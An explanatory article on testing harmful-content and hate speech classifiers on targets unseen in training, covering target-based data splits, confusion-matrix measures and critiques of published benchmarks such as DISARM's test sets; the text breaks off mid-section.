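# Testing harmful-content classifiers on targets absent from their training data

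## What is tested, and why the target matters

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of online content will harm someone. Platforms use these classifiers to decide what to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator. Developers usually build them by supervised training, in which people label a few thousand examples as harmful or harmless and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. The examples concern particular targets, meaning the people, organisations or groups that the content refers to and may harm. Once deployed, the classifier is also used on content about other targets, and it may perform worse on them even if it scored well on the targets in its training data.

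### From a post to a judgement

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. These services show the usual arrangement, in which a customer sends a text and gets back a score for each category of harm. The customer then picks a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text, and decides whether to delete flagged texts, put them behind an age barrier, add a warning label or send them to a human moderator.

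Datasets differ in what they count as harm and in the range of possible targets. Under most definitions, hate speech attacks people for an attribute such as religion or ethnicity. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition of harm that includes defamation, mental abuse and damage to a public image. One of its memes likens CNN, ABC and other American broadcasters to China, implying that the broadcasters censor the news. The paper counts this meme as harmful to the broadcasters, although it is neither hateful nor offensive by the paper's definitions.

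Most classifiers assign one label to the whole post. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues, 2021) describes the common form of the task as deciding whether a text contains hate speech or offensive language. That works well enough unless a post mentions two people and attacks only one of them, because a single label doesn't show which one is the target.

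*DISARM* (Sharma, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a meme that accuses the Clintons of getting their relatives into government jobs. The meme mentions both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and it harms her but not him. A classifier that judges the whole post would be correct to return "harmful", but that answer does not distinguish the two politicians. The alternative is to judge item-target pairs, each consisting of one piece of content and one target it mentions, labelled by whether the content harms that target. The classifier then receives the meme together with a name, and should flag it for "Hillary Clinton" but not for "Donald Trump". This meme yields five pairs, since it also refers to Bill Clinton and the Democrats (both harmed) and to the White House (not harmed).

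A correct label for a post is poor evidence that a model has identified the right victim. In *HarmTrace*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to label memes and, for the harmful ones, to give the target's category, its name, the words that mention it and the part of the image that shows it. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, labelled 75.9% of all test memes correctly but produced a fully correct record for only 28.3% of the harmful ones. Comparing these figures overstates the gap between labelling a meme and identifying its target, because they cover different sets of memes and a record counts as wrong if any of its four fields is wrong. On the target's name alone, the model scored about 61 out of 100, still far from reliable. The pair task is easier in one respect, because the classifier is given the name and only has to judge it.

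### Learning the name instead of the attack

Training favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. In the *DISARM* data, Joe Biden appears 333 times as the victim of a meme and 47 times as a harmless mention, so a classifier that simply flagged every pair containing his name would be right 88% of the time. The Green Party has 189 harmless mentions and at most five harmful ones, so labelling every mention of it harmless would be even more accurate. A classifier that had learned only these two rules would get excellent results on new memes about Biden and the Green Party, despite having learned nothing about attacks.

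*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between who is being discussed and how they are being discussed. The problem predates meme research. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "She makes me happy to be gay", which a model may judge abusive because it contains the word "gay". The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) traces such errors to the contexts in which words appear in the training data. "Muslims" and "Islam" often appear in comments labelled Islamophobic, so the model associates the words themselves with the toxic label.

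Suppose a meme attacks a newcomer to politics and mentions a second newcomer in passing. A classifier that relies on names will miss the attack because it hasn't learned to associate either name with harm. A classifier that relies on hostile wording will catch the attack, but it may also flag the meme's pairing with the bystander, whose name appears among the same hostile words. Only testing by pairs exposes this false alarm, since the post as a whole is harmful. To get both pairs right, the classifier has to connect the wording to the person it is aimed at. Real classifiers presumably combine these approaches, and nobody can tell from a score on familiar targets how much they rely on each.

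A classifier that relies on group names also raises false alarms when it sees names it knows. Hartmann and colleagues ran Google's service on 400 statements about Jews, half of them toxic, from a partly machine-written dataset named ToxiGen. It flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The auditors also reviewed a sample of missed hate speech by hand. Depending on the service, between 8% and 15% of the causes they recorded were paraphrases of the target, including terms for a group that the service did not recognise. The services missed these attacks, which lacked the familiar name, even though the groups were not new.

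Those tests date from 2024, and newer classifiers built on large language models look better on false alarms than on misses. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with the names of seven groups, changing nothing else. Across the four models tested, changing the name reversed the verdict for some group in 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates. Differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared once the wording was the same. The clearest excess of misses was for women, a target that training data usually include. The experiment therefore shows that verdicts still depend on the name, but not how much worse a classifier does when the name is absent from its training data.

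### Where new targets come from

Some new targets arrive on a schedule, as election candidates do, but others appear without warning. Pramanick and colleagues built their collection of 3,544 memes around COVID-19, using searches such as "Wuhan Virus Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes" that would have meant nothing to anyone labelling data in 2018. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, use language models to write training examples for hate speech detectors, and designed their method so that developers can extend it to new groups and emerging targets. They also note that older data contain few examples of some groups they do cover: in HateXplain, a widely used collection of social media posts, the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled cases and the ten least frequent for 2.7% combined. Chen and colleagues add that users create new forums and hashtags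 every day, each a possible new subject of attack, and conclude that constant retraining is impractical.

Some groups were already being attacked before any policy covered them. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) added three such groups to HateCheck: Trump voters, furries (people who identify with animal characters) and homeless people. It included them on the ground that definitions of hate speech often leave them out.

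Text about a new target may also contain new insults, and a classifier can fail on either. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) therefore separates the two in its benchmark. One test combines unseen targets with familiar threats and slurs, another combines familiar targets with unseen threats and slurs, and a further test makes both new. Without some such separation, a drop in performance on new targets could be due to new language.

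### Seen, partly seen and wholly unseen targets

How new a target is depends on what the labelled training data contain about it.

- A **seen target** appears in the training data, including as the object of harm.
- A **partly seen target** appears in the training data, but never as the object of harm.
- A **wholly unseen target** appears nowhere in the labelled training data.

For a classifier trained on memes from one election, the main candidates are seen targets because many of the memes attacked them. A governor who appeared only in the background of harmless memes is partly seen. Someone who entered politics two years later is wholly unseen, even if their name appeared in the web text used to pretrain the underlying language model, because the definition covers only labelled examples.

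The three cases have no obvious order of difficulty, because the middle one poses a problem of its own. Every training example that names the governor is harmless, so a classifier that relies on names will have wrongly learned to treat the governor's name as a sign of harmless content, while it will have learned nothing about the later arrival's name. Tests are needed to determine which problem does more damage to the classifier's accuracy.

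Sharma and colleagues set out this three-way test in *DISARM*, using memes about US politics. They scored each classifier on a separate test set for each kind of target.

The seen and unseen categories apply to pairs of a post and a target, not to whole posts. Chen and colleagues define their task so that every test post contains at least one target absent from training, but a post can also mention familiar targets. If such a post is scored as a whole, the classifier may get credit for recognising a familiar target. Splitting the post into pairs places each familiar target in the seen set and each new one in the unseen set.

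### Open-class testing and open-set recognition

*DISARM* uses the term "open-class testing" for testing with fixed labels (harmful, not harmful) on whatever targets occur, whether or not they were in training. The name is slightly misleading, since the set of classes is fixed. For example, *Classification is a RAG problem* added furries to HateCheck as a new target but kept the labels "hateful" and "not hateful".

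Open-set recognition is a different problem, in which the labels are new. An image classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, should report that a picture of a horse belongs to neither class, and researchers score such systems on whether they reject unfamiliar classes this way. A moderation classifier that declined to classify posts about unfamiliar politicians would be useless, because it has to decide whether those posts attack them.

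The same new target can pose either problem, depending on how a developer sets up the task. If the classifier must choose the victim from a list of twenty politicians, a twenty-first is a new label and the problem is open-set. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues note that a system with a closed list like this cannot identify any target that was unknown when it was developed. If the classifier instead receives the target's name with the post and only decides whether the post is harmful, the twenty-first politician is one more input. Readers of papers on "open-world" or "zero-shot" detection should check which of the two problems was tested.

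### The confusion matrix

Every measure used in these tests comes from the four counts in a confusion matrix, which compares the classifier's predictions with the true labels. For example, a test might have 100 item-target pairs, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | 15 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 20 |
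| **Truly harmless** | 10 (false positives, FP) | 70 (true negatives, TN) | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The five false negatives are missed attacks and the ten false positives are false alarms.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of cases that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all cases | 20/100 = 20% |
| Accuracy | share of verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / all cases | 85/100 = 85% |
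| Harmful-class recall | share of harmful cases that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 15/20 = 75% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 15/25 = 60% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless cases that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| F1, harmful class | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 30/45 = 0.667 |
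| F1, harmless class | the same, with the classes exchanged | 2TN / (2TN + FN + FP) | 140/155 = 0.903 |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of the two F1 scores | (F1 harmful + F1 harmless) / 2 | 0.785 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. When harmful cases are rare, a classifier that flags nearly everything has high recall but low precision, and therefore a low F1. Macro-F1 gives the 20 harmful pairs as much weight as the 80 harmless ones.

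The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases the classifier misses, or 1 minus harmful-class recall, which is 25% here. Hartmann and colleagues call a high false negative rate under-moderation and a high false positive rate over-moderation. Wang and Song report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on the two classes. Here recall is 75% for harmful cases and 70/80 = 87.5% for harmless ones, so balanced accuracy is 81.25%.

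Macro-F1 can be computed in two ways. Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes gives 0.785 for this table. Some software instead averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages, which gives 0.789. The difference is larger when one class has high precision and low recall and the other has the reverse, so comparisons between papers should use the same method.

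## Building test sets of seen, partly seen and unseen targets

Researchers usually divide a dataset at random into training data, validation data (for tuning the classifier) and test data. Any target that comes up often then lands in all three, so the test measures performance on seen targets and little else. Testing the other two cases takes a split by target, which the tester makes before training:

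1. List every target the data mention, in harmless items as well as harmful ones.
2. Merge the different names of each target and link overlapping groups.
3. Choose which targets to hold out, and whether each will be partly seen or wholly unseen.
4. Remove them from the training and validation data. For a wholly unseen target, remove every item that mentions it. For a partly seen target, remove only the items that harm it.
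5. Decide what to do with items that name both a held-out target and a kept one.
6. Search the remaining training data for traces of the held-out targets.

All this requires access to the training data, which outside auditors of a commercial service rarely have.

### Listing and merging targets

Many datasets record a target only when the content is harmful. In Li and colleagues' meme dataset, Meme3W, the target fields of harmless memes are empty. A politician who appeared in fifty harmless training memes and no harmful ones would therefore look wholly unseen. For their test data, Sharma and colleagues used software to find names in each meme's text and recognise faces in its image. Annotators then listed everyone the meme referred to before deciding whom it harmed.

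The same target often appears under several names. In Sharma and colleagues' list of the most frequent names in Ext-Harm-P, their dataset of memes about US politics, "black" and "african american" are separate entries. "Black" has seven harmful mentions, while "african american" has 47 harmless ones and at most five harmful ones. If a tester held out "african american" without merging the two, the training data would still contain attacks on the same people, and the tester would wrongly count the target as unseen.

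Li and colleagues drew up a list of equivalent names for targets, reviewed it by hand and finalized it before evaluating any model. The list merges "Jewish people" with "Jews", but keeps "Asian people" separate from "Chinese people" and "Black women" separate from "women". These distinctions are correct for scoring whether a model has named the right victim, which is how they use the list. Holding out targets needs a further rule, because a tester who removes examples labelled "women" but keeps those labelled "Black women" still has attacks on women in the training data. Overlapping groups should keep their own labels but be removed from the training data together.

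I would do the same for names that share a distinctive word. Ext-Harm-P reasonably lists "republican party", "republican voter" and "republican" separately, because a party and its voters are different targets. But a classifier that has learned to react to "republican" has learned something about all three.

Some terms cover many groups. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) reports that posts targeting six or seven groups in Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, often use inclusive terms such as "non-white". If such a post stays in the training data, the classifier is exposed to an attack on every group the term covers.

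### Removing the held-out targets

A target is worth holding out only if the dataset has enough harmful items about it. Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, kept race, religion and sexual orientation from the HateXplain dataset but dropped gender, origin and "other" because each had fewer than 60 posts labelled as hate speech. Such a rule selects well-documented targets, but many of the new targets on a platform will be obscure.

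Posts about unseen targets need to be kept out of the validation data as well as the training data, because developers use validation data to choose between versions of a classifier and often to set its threshold. Ludwig and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation posts from the training categories, reasoning that a developer facing a new target would have no labelled posts about it to tune on.

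Items that mention two targets are harder to assign to training or test data. If a post attacks a kept target and mentions a held-out one in passing, deleting the held-out pair from the training data still leaves the held-out target's name in the training text. Ludwig and colleagues discarded every post with more than one target group. That separates the groups, but it removes the posts that test whether a classifier can identify who is under attack. When each pair has its own label, a better solution is to move the whole post into the test data and score each pair separately. This leaves less training data but keeps the difficult cases.

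The final search should cover nicknames, misspellings, hashtags and, for memes, faces. Labels help where a text search fails. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* can treat "woman", "she" and "her" as expressions for one group because annotators had marked the words that refer to the target. Without those labels, a search for "she" returns posts that mention any woman or girl.

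Artificially added examples also need checking. Ludwig and colleagues enlarged their dataset to nearly three times its size by machine-translating posts into German, French and Spanish and back. These copies keep the original post's target, so it is safer to split the dataset first and then copy only the training posts. Even a perfect search of the training posts cannot remove what a language model learned about a target's name in pretraining.

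### The three test sets of Ext-Harm-P

Ext-Harm-P contains 4,446 examples, each pairing a meme with one target. Sharma and colleagues report these counts:

| Set | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,206 | 2,412 | 3,618 |
| Validation | 72 | 144 | 216 |
| Whole test split | 316 | 296 | 612 |
| Test Set A: seen | 316 | 296 | 612 |
| Test Set B: not seen as harmful | 27 | 94 | 121 |
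| Test Set C: wholly unseen | 16 | 76 | 92 |

Software created the harmless training pairs by matching target names to the text of each meme, so a target can count as partly seen because of an automatic match.

Test Set A has the same counts as the whole test split, although Sharma and colleagues describe it as containing only targets seen in training. The training, validation and test splits add up to the published total of 4,446, which leaves no examples for Sets B and C. If B and C come from the test split, at least 121 of the 612 pairs in A have targets that A is meant to exclude. The score on A would then mix seen and unseen targets, and would probably make the drop in score on new targets look smaller than it is. Otherwise, B and C must come from examples outside the published total, or from training runs that the paper does not describe.

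It is also unclear whether Set C is part of Set B. The description of B, targets not seen as harmful during training, also fits targets that never appeared in training at all. If B includes C, then 92 of B's 121 pairs concern wholly unseen targets, and only 11 harmful and 18 harmless pairs concern partly seen ones. Comparing B with C would then give little evidence about whether seeing a target only in harmless examples misleads a classifier, because B would consist mostly of C. If the two sets are separate, B has 27 harmful pairs about partly seen targets, which is still few but enough for a real comparison.

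The readme in Sharma and colleagues' code repository lists a requirements file, a notebook and a script, but no file assigning pairs to test sets.

The published scores offer a partial check on whether C is nested in B, since a subset cannot contain more correct verdicts than the full set. VisualBERT-COCO, one of the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues used for comparison, correctly passed 91% of the harmless pairs in C (about 69 of 76) and 61% of those in B (about 57 of 94). If these figures are correct and come from the same trained model, C is not nested in B. However, the scores of Sharma and colleagues' own classifier are compatible with nesting. The paper also contains at least one mistake, as it gives the harmful-class recall of another classifier, XLNet, on Set B as 0.56 in the text and 0.22 in the table. I would therefore treat B as a mixture of unknown proportions.

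Anyone publishing a new test can prevent both problems by releasing a list of the test pairs that gives each pair's target and set. The partly seen set should explicitly exclude wholly unseen targets.

### Choosing what to leave out

Leaving out one target at a time makes the fullest use of a dataset. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*. Their models write replies to hate speech, but the same way of splitting the data can also be used for classifiers. They took 600 pairs of hate speech and reply for each of five targets: Muslims, migrants, women, LGBT+ people and Jews. They trained five versions of a model, leaving a different target out of each, and tested each version on the 600 pairs for the target it had not seen. Because the numbers were equal, every version lost the same amount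 of training data.

The replies came closest to the human-written ones when the missing target was Muslims or women. Tekiroğlu and colleagues attribute this to related targets that remained in the training data, Jews for Muslims and LGBT+ people for women. In support, they found that a model's replies were closer to the human ones when the human replies for the missing target resembled those for the most closely related target in training. The correlation between the novelty of the human replies and the closeness of the model's averaged -0.889, and it weakened to -0.416 when they left the most closely related target out of the calculation. This is suggestive, but it rests on five targets, and they did not retrain the models without the related targets. If they are right, leaving out one target tests a classifier on a new target when it has trained on related ones, which is the right test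 for a new election candidate.

Holding out two groups together, as Chen and colleagues do, takes fewer training runs. The tester can also choose the pair so as to remove a target along with the one most closely related to it.

Holding out a whole category, such as religion, removes all the related targets in that category from the training data. Ludwig and colleagues used a stricter version, training on a single category and testing on the other two. This kind of split suits a platform that is about to extend its policy to a new kind of target. But attacks on religions have their own vocabulary, so the test set contains new insults as well as new targets.

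*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* includes two kinds of unseen target in its benchmark. Some, such as Mongolians and Puerto Ricans, are new groups within a familiar category. Others belong to categories absent from the training data, namely pregnancy, serious diseases and veteran status. Language models wrote the test posts, which avoids the shortage of real examples, but such posts need careful checking because an expert found that only 76.25% of a sample were correctly labelled.

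Splitting by date most closely matches what happens on a platform, where developers train on past posts and classify new ones. Ludwig and colleagues mention time periods as another possible way to divide hate speech, and their example of a new target, virologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, would have appeared in such a split. The later period would contain new targets in their natural proportions and the language people used about them. But most of its posts would probably still concern familiar targets, so the tester has to sort the later pairs into seen, partly seen and unseen before scoring them. Slang and topics also change over time, so a split by date is better for predicting performance than for explaining a drop.

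### One dataset or several

Researchers often test generalisation by training on one dataset and testing on another. *xList-Hate* (2026) does this with datasets that differ in size, domain, annotation guidelines and conceptual scope. Zhang and colleagues point out that their four test collections also use different labelling schemes, one of them based on severity. A classifier that still scores well despite all these differences is probably robust, but if its score falls, the test doesn't show how much of the fall is due to new targets.

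Differences in labelling can make a correct classification count as an error. *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023) combines six collections of tweets. Two have labels for misogyny only, so a racist tweet in them counts as harmless. A classifier trained on racism elsewhere could correctly flag that tweet, and the test would record a false positive. Another collection covers both racism and sexism but has a single harmless class, which Bourgeade and colleagues duplicated to serve both topics. Anyone training on one topic and testing on the other would have to keep the same harmless tweets from appearing in both sets.

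Differences between datasets can also be large enough to hide the effect of the target. Bourgeade and colleagues trained HateBERT, a language model adapted to abusive text, on tweets about immigrants from the HatEval collection. It reached a macro-F1 of 38.5 on HatEval's test tweets about immigrants. When trained on a different, general collection, the same model scored 66.1 on those tweets. They suspect that HatEval's training and test tweets differ markedly. A tester who took 38.5 as the score for a seen target would conclude that training on other data helps.

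Using one consistently labelled dataset avoids most of these complications. The annotators followed the same rules for every target, so a change of rules cannot explain a drop in performance. HateXplain, with about 20,000 posts, allows this test because its annotators marked the target group on normal and offensive posts as well as hateful ones. The tester can therefore keep harmless posts about a group out of training, as a wholly unseen target requires, and use them to measure false alarms.

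At least two other datasets may offer target labels on harmless posts, although Ludwig and colleagues wrote that they knew of no others. Chen and colleagues used both. In Measuring Hate Speech, annotators marked the targets associated with each post. In a collection from Jigsaw, a subset of the posts has tags for the identities they mention. A tester should use only that subset, since an untagged post may still mention a held-out group.

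### Removing duplicates does not separate targets

Researchers who report that their training and test data do not overlap may mean only that no item appears in both. Tekiroğlu and colleagues, for example, made an ordinary split in which no piece of hate speech appeared in more than one set, but every set had the same mix of targets. The model was therefore tested on new texts about targets it had already seen in training.

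Meme3W, a recent example, contains 10,662 memes that Li and colleagues gathered from four older datasets. They assigned 9,066 to training, 533 to validation and 1,063 to testing. They compared the images pixel by pixel to exclude exact duplicates, then looked for near-duplicates with perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar codes. They reviewed the near-duplicates by hand and put each confirmed group into a single split. These checks stop a model from scoring well by remembering a particular meme.

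Removing duplicates from Meme3W does not separate the targets in its training and test sets, because two different memes attacking the same person are not duplicates. Li and colleagues did not set out to test unseen targets, and they report no step that keeps a target out of training. All four of their broad target categories (group background, gender, religion and caste, and health condition) appear in the test set. A high score on Meme3W is therefore no evidence of how well a classifier handles new targets.

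Test sets with separate targets can still contain near-duplicates of training examples. Li and colleagues kept recurring meme templates as distinct examples when the text or image content differed. If a template appears in training with one politician's name and in the test set with another's, the test repeats a joke from training even if the second politician never appeared there. A test on new targets therefore needs checks for both repeated targets and near-duplicates, and the search for near-duplicates should ignore the names.

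### A small example

Suppose a dataset contains twelve posts about a local election. Ruiz is the mayor, Holt is a councillor and Okafor is a newcomer whom some posts call "Dr O". The tester chooses Ruiz as the seen target, Holt as the partly seen target and Okafor as the unseen target.

| Post | Targets and labels | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruiz, harmful | Training |
| 2 | Ruiz, harmless | Training |
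| 3 | Holt, harmless | Training |
| 4 | Ruiz, harmful; Holt, harmless | Training |
| 5 | Ruiz, harmful | Seen test set |
| 6 | Ruiz, harmless | Seen test set |
| 7 | Holt, harmful | Partly seen test set |
| 8 | Holt, harmless | Partly seen test set |
| 9 | Okafor, harmful | Wholly unseen test set |
| 10 | "Dr O", harmless | Wholly unseen test set |
| 11 | Okafor, harmful; Ruiz, harmless | Okafor pair: wholly unseen; Ruiz pair: seen |
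| 12 | Holt, harmful; Okafor, harmless | Holt pair: partly seen; Okafor pair: wholly unseen |

The seen test set has one harmful pair and two harmless pairs, the partly seen set has two harmful and one harmless, and the wholly unseen set has two harmful and two harmless. A real split would also need validation posts, which could include attacks on Ruiz but only harmless mentions of Holt, and could not mention Okafor at all.

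Post 4 can stay in the training data because the classifier learns from pairs, and the pair with Holt is harmless. A classifier trained on whole posts would instead be trained on Holt's name in a post labelled harmful, so post 4 would have to be removed to keep Holt a clean example of a partly seen target.

Post 11 has to stay out of training because it names Okafor, even though its mention of Ruiz is harmless. Post 10 also has to stay out, because the merging step identified "Dr O" as Okafor. A tester who missed that might have put the post in the training data as a harmless post about someone else, and Okafor would have become a partly seen target without anyone knowing.

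## Why recall on harmful content matters more than accuracy

Harmful posts are usually the minority on platforms and in test sets drawn from real posts. Accuracy counts every correct verdict equally, so a classifier can have high accuracy even when its recall on harmful posts is close to zero.

### The most accurate classifier on Test Set C

Test Set C, the wholly unseen set from Sharma and colleagues, has 16 harmful pairs and 76 harmless ones. A rule that never flags anything misses all 16 harmful pairs but still has an accuracy of 76/92 = 82.6%. None of the fifteen classifiers and variants that Sharma and colleagues tested on this set was as accurate.

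The closest was VisualBERT-COCO, a model that processes text and images together, with an accuracy of 77.1%. Its published rates imply this confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| **Truly harmless** | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| **Total** | 9 | 83 | 92 |

The most accurate classifier in the comparison caught two of the sixteen attacks. The published figures are averages over five runs, but these whole numbers reproduce the reported recall, precision and accuracy almost exactly.

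Sharma and colleagues' own classifier, also named DISARM, had a lower accuracy of 73.9%. It caught about 11 of the 16 attacks and raised about 19 false alarms. These counts are approximate because no single table of counts matches all of its published rates. A team that chose by accuracy would have picked VisualBERT-COCO and missed about nine more attacks.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody would choose them today. The arithmetic applies to any classifier, however:

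accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

Harmful pairs make up 17.4% of Test Set C, so the harmless pairs have almost five times their weight in the accuracy score. If a new version of a classifier flags one percentage point more of the harmless pairs, it has to catch nearly five points more of the harmful ones to keep the same accuracy.

### High recall from flagging almost everything

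Recall alone is just as easy to inflate, because a rule that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Sharma and colleagues also tested ViLBERT CC, which had the highest recall on Test Set C, at 0.72, compared with 0.12 for VisualBERT-COCO. They take the difference as a sign that pretraining data should be close to the task.

The results on the harmless pairs suggest another explanation. ViLBERT CC flagged 74% of the harmless pairs and 72% of the harmful ones, so flagging three pairs in four at random would have worked about as well. VisualBERT-COCO flagged 9% of the harmless pairs and 12% of the harmful ones, which is also close to chance. The two models differed mainly in how often they flagged pairs, and neither showed much ability to tell attacks from harmless mentions. DISARM did, flagging about 70% of the harmful pairs and 24% of the harmless ones.

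Comparing recall with the false positive rate is a quick check on any published result. If the two are equal, a flag carries no information about whether the content is harmful.

### The same problem in newer models

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small language models to judge sentences one at a time. They report that recall was often above 85–95%, but that the models often called 60–70% of sentences harmful when only 10–40% were. The 60–70% figure applies to two of the models, Llama and Mistral, on two of the three datasets. On the third, where 11% of the comments were toxic, those two models flagged about 37%.

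These figures give Llama a false positive rate of about 60% on the hate speech dataset. Of every 100 sentences, 38 were hateful, and Llama's recall was 89%, so it caught about 34 of them. It flagged 71 sentences in all, so it also flagged about 37 of the 62 harmless ones. The paper uses "PPV" to mean the share of sentences flagged, although the abbreviation usually stands for positive predictive value, or precision.

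In two 2026 benchmarks, pairs of models had nearly the same accuracy but made very different errors. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, which take written instructions like a language model but return a fixed choice or a probability instead of prose. One of their tests used 14,123 HateXplain posts labelled offensive or normal. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

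| Model | Source | Accuracy | Harmful-class recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | Mazzoni and Failla | 59.6% | 6.1% | about 2% |
| Jev | Mazzoni and Failla | 59.8% | 90.7% | about 63% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Hu | 85.6% | 80.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hu | 86.4% | 91.3% | 18.6% |

The false positive rates for Laya and Jev follow from their published precision and recall. Laya missed 94% of the offensive posts, even though 72.3% of its flags were correct. Accuracy can hide poor recall even when the classes are balanced. In Hu's comparison, gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B differ in accuracy by less than one point, but gpt-5.4-mini missed more than twice as much harmful content and raised about half as many false alarms.

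Some researchers now report which kind of error dominates. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) subtract the false positive rate from the miss rate. They trained LLaVA, an open model for images and text, on memes labelled hateful or not. Training raised its accuracy from 0.68 to 0.73, but the trained model missed 75% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a difference of 0.74. Hu subtracts in the opposite direction, so a positive number in Hu's results means the false positive rate is higher than the miss rate.

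The difference between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate helps identify a classifier that is more prone to one type of error, but it doesn't measure how many errors the classifier makes. The difference is zero for a classifier with 5% misses and 5% false alarms, and also for one that flags posts by tossing a coin. Evaluations should therefore report both rates alongside the difference.

None of these tests separates seen from unseen targets, but the weaknesses they show in the measures also apply when testing on new targets.

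### Choosing a measure

The safest simple metric is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The tester decides what share of harmless posts the platform may flag, sets the threshold to match, and reports the resulting recall. Flagging everything then doesn't improve a classifier's score. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in specialised domains, uses limits of 1% and 5%. Its model caught 86.2% of harmful prompts at the 1% limit.

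Small differences in the false positive rate matter when most content is harmless. *TWGuard* (2026) compares versions of a safety classifier trained in different ways. Their overall performance was similar, but their false positive rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.7%. On a million harmless messages, those rates would produce 2,000 and 17,000 false alarms.

A strict limit on false alarms requires a large set of harmless cases. In Test Set C, a single false alarm is 1.3% of the harmless pairs, so a 1% limit would allow none, and recall would depend on the score of the highest-scoring harmless meme.

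Recall at a fixed precision suits a platform whose main constraint is moderators' time. Such a platform might require that at least half of the posts sent to moderators are harmful, then choose the classifier that catches the most harmful posts while meeting that requirement. However, precision also depends on prevalence, so it can differ between seen and unseen test sets even if the classifier performs equally well on both kinds of target. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial moderation service, reports recall and the false positive rate and calculates precision for several assumed prevalences.

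Macro-F1 is the most common summary in research papers. It is better than accuracy, because a rule that never flags anything scores zero on the harmful class. On Test Set C that rule's macro-F1 is 0.452, well below DISARM's 0.641. It still beats nine of the fifteen classifiers and variants. Macro-F1 also gives similar scores to classifiers that no moderator would consider similar:

| Classifier on Test Set C | Macro-F1 | Harmful pairs caught | Harmless pairs flagged |
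|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 0.505 | 7 of 16 | 36% |
| VisualBERT-COCO | 0.511 | 2 of 16 | 9% |
| MMBT | 0.514 | 9 of 16 | 41% |

Weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, penalizes missed harmful content even less. Herrmann and colleagues' trained LLaVA has a weighted F1 of 0.67 despite missing three in four hateful memes.

Threshold-free metrics measure how well a classifier ranks cases. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

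AUROC can show when recall and F1 have risen only because a classifier flags more posts. Mazzoni and Failla gave Laya five similar, already labelled posts to consult before each verdict on HateXplain. Its recall rose from 70.1% to 98.4% and its F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%. (These figures come from asking Laya for a probability, while those in the table above come from asking it to choose a label.) But its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, barely above chance, and it flagged 97.4% of all posts.

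On posts from the social network Bluesky, by contrast, the same change raised Laya's AUROC from 0.658 to 0.723, while its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5% because it flagged far too many posts at the threshold in use. A good ranking is of little use to a platform if the threshold is badly set. AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that would flag half of all harmless posts, which no platform would adopt.

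Sometimes a tester cannot calculate a threshold-free score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) uses recall, the false positive rate and F1 instead, because many commercial services do not provide the underlying scores.

### Putting a price on errors

If a platform can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, it can combine the two into a cost. Hu uses this formula:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the prevalence of harmful content, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful cases missed, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. R is the average loss per post, with one false alarm counted as 1. Multiplying R by the number of posts gives the total loss, which is simply the number of false alarms plus λ times the number of misses.

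For Test Set C, the costs are:

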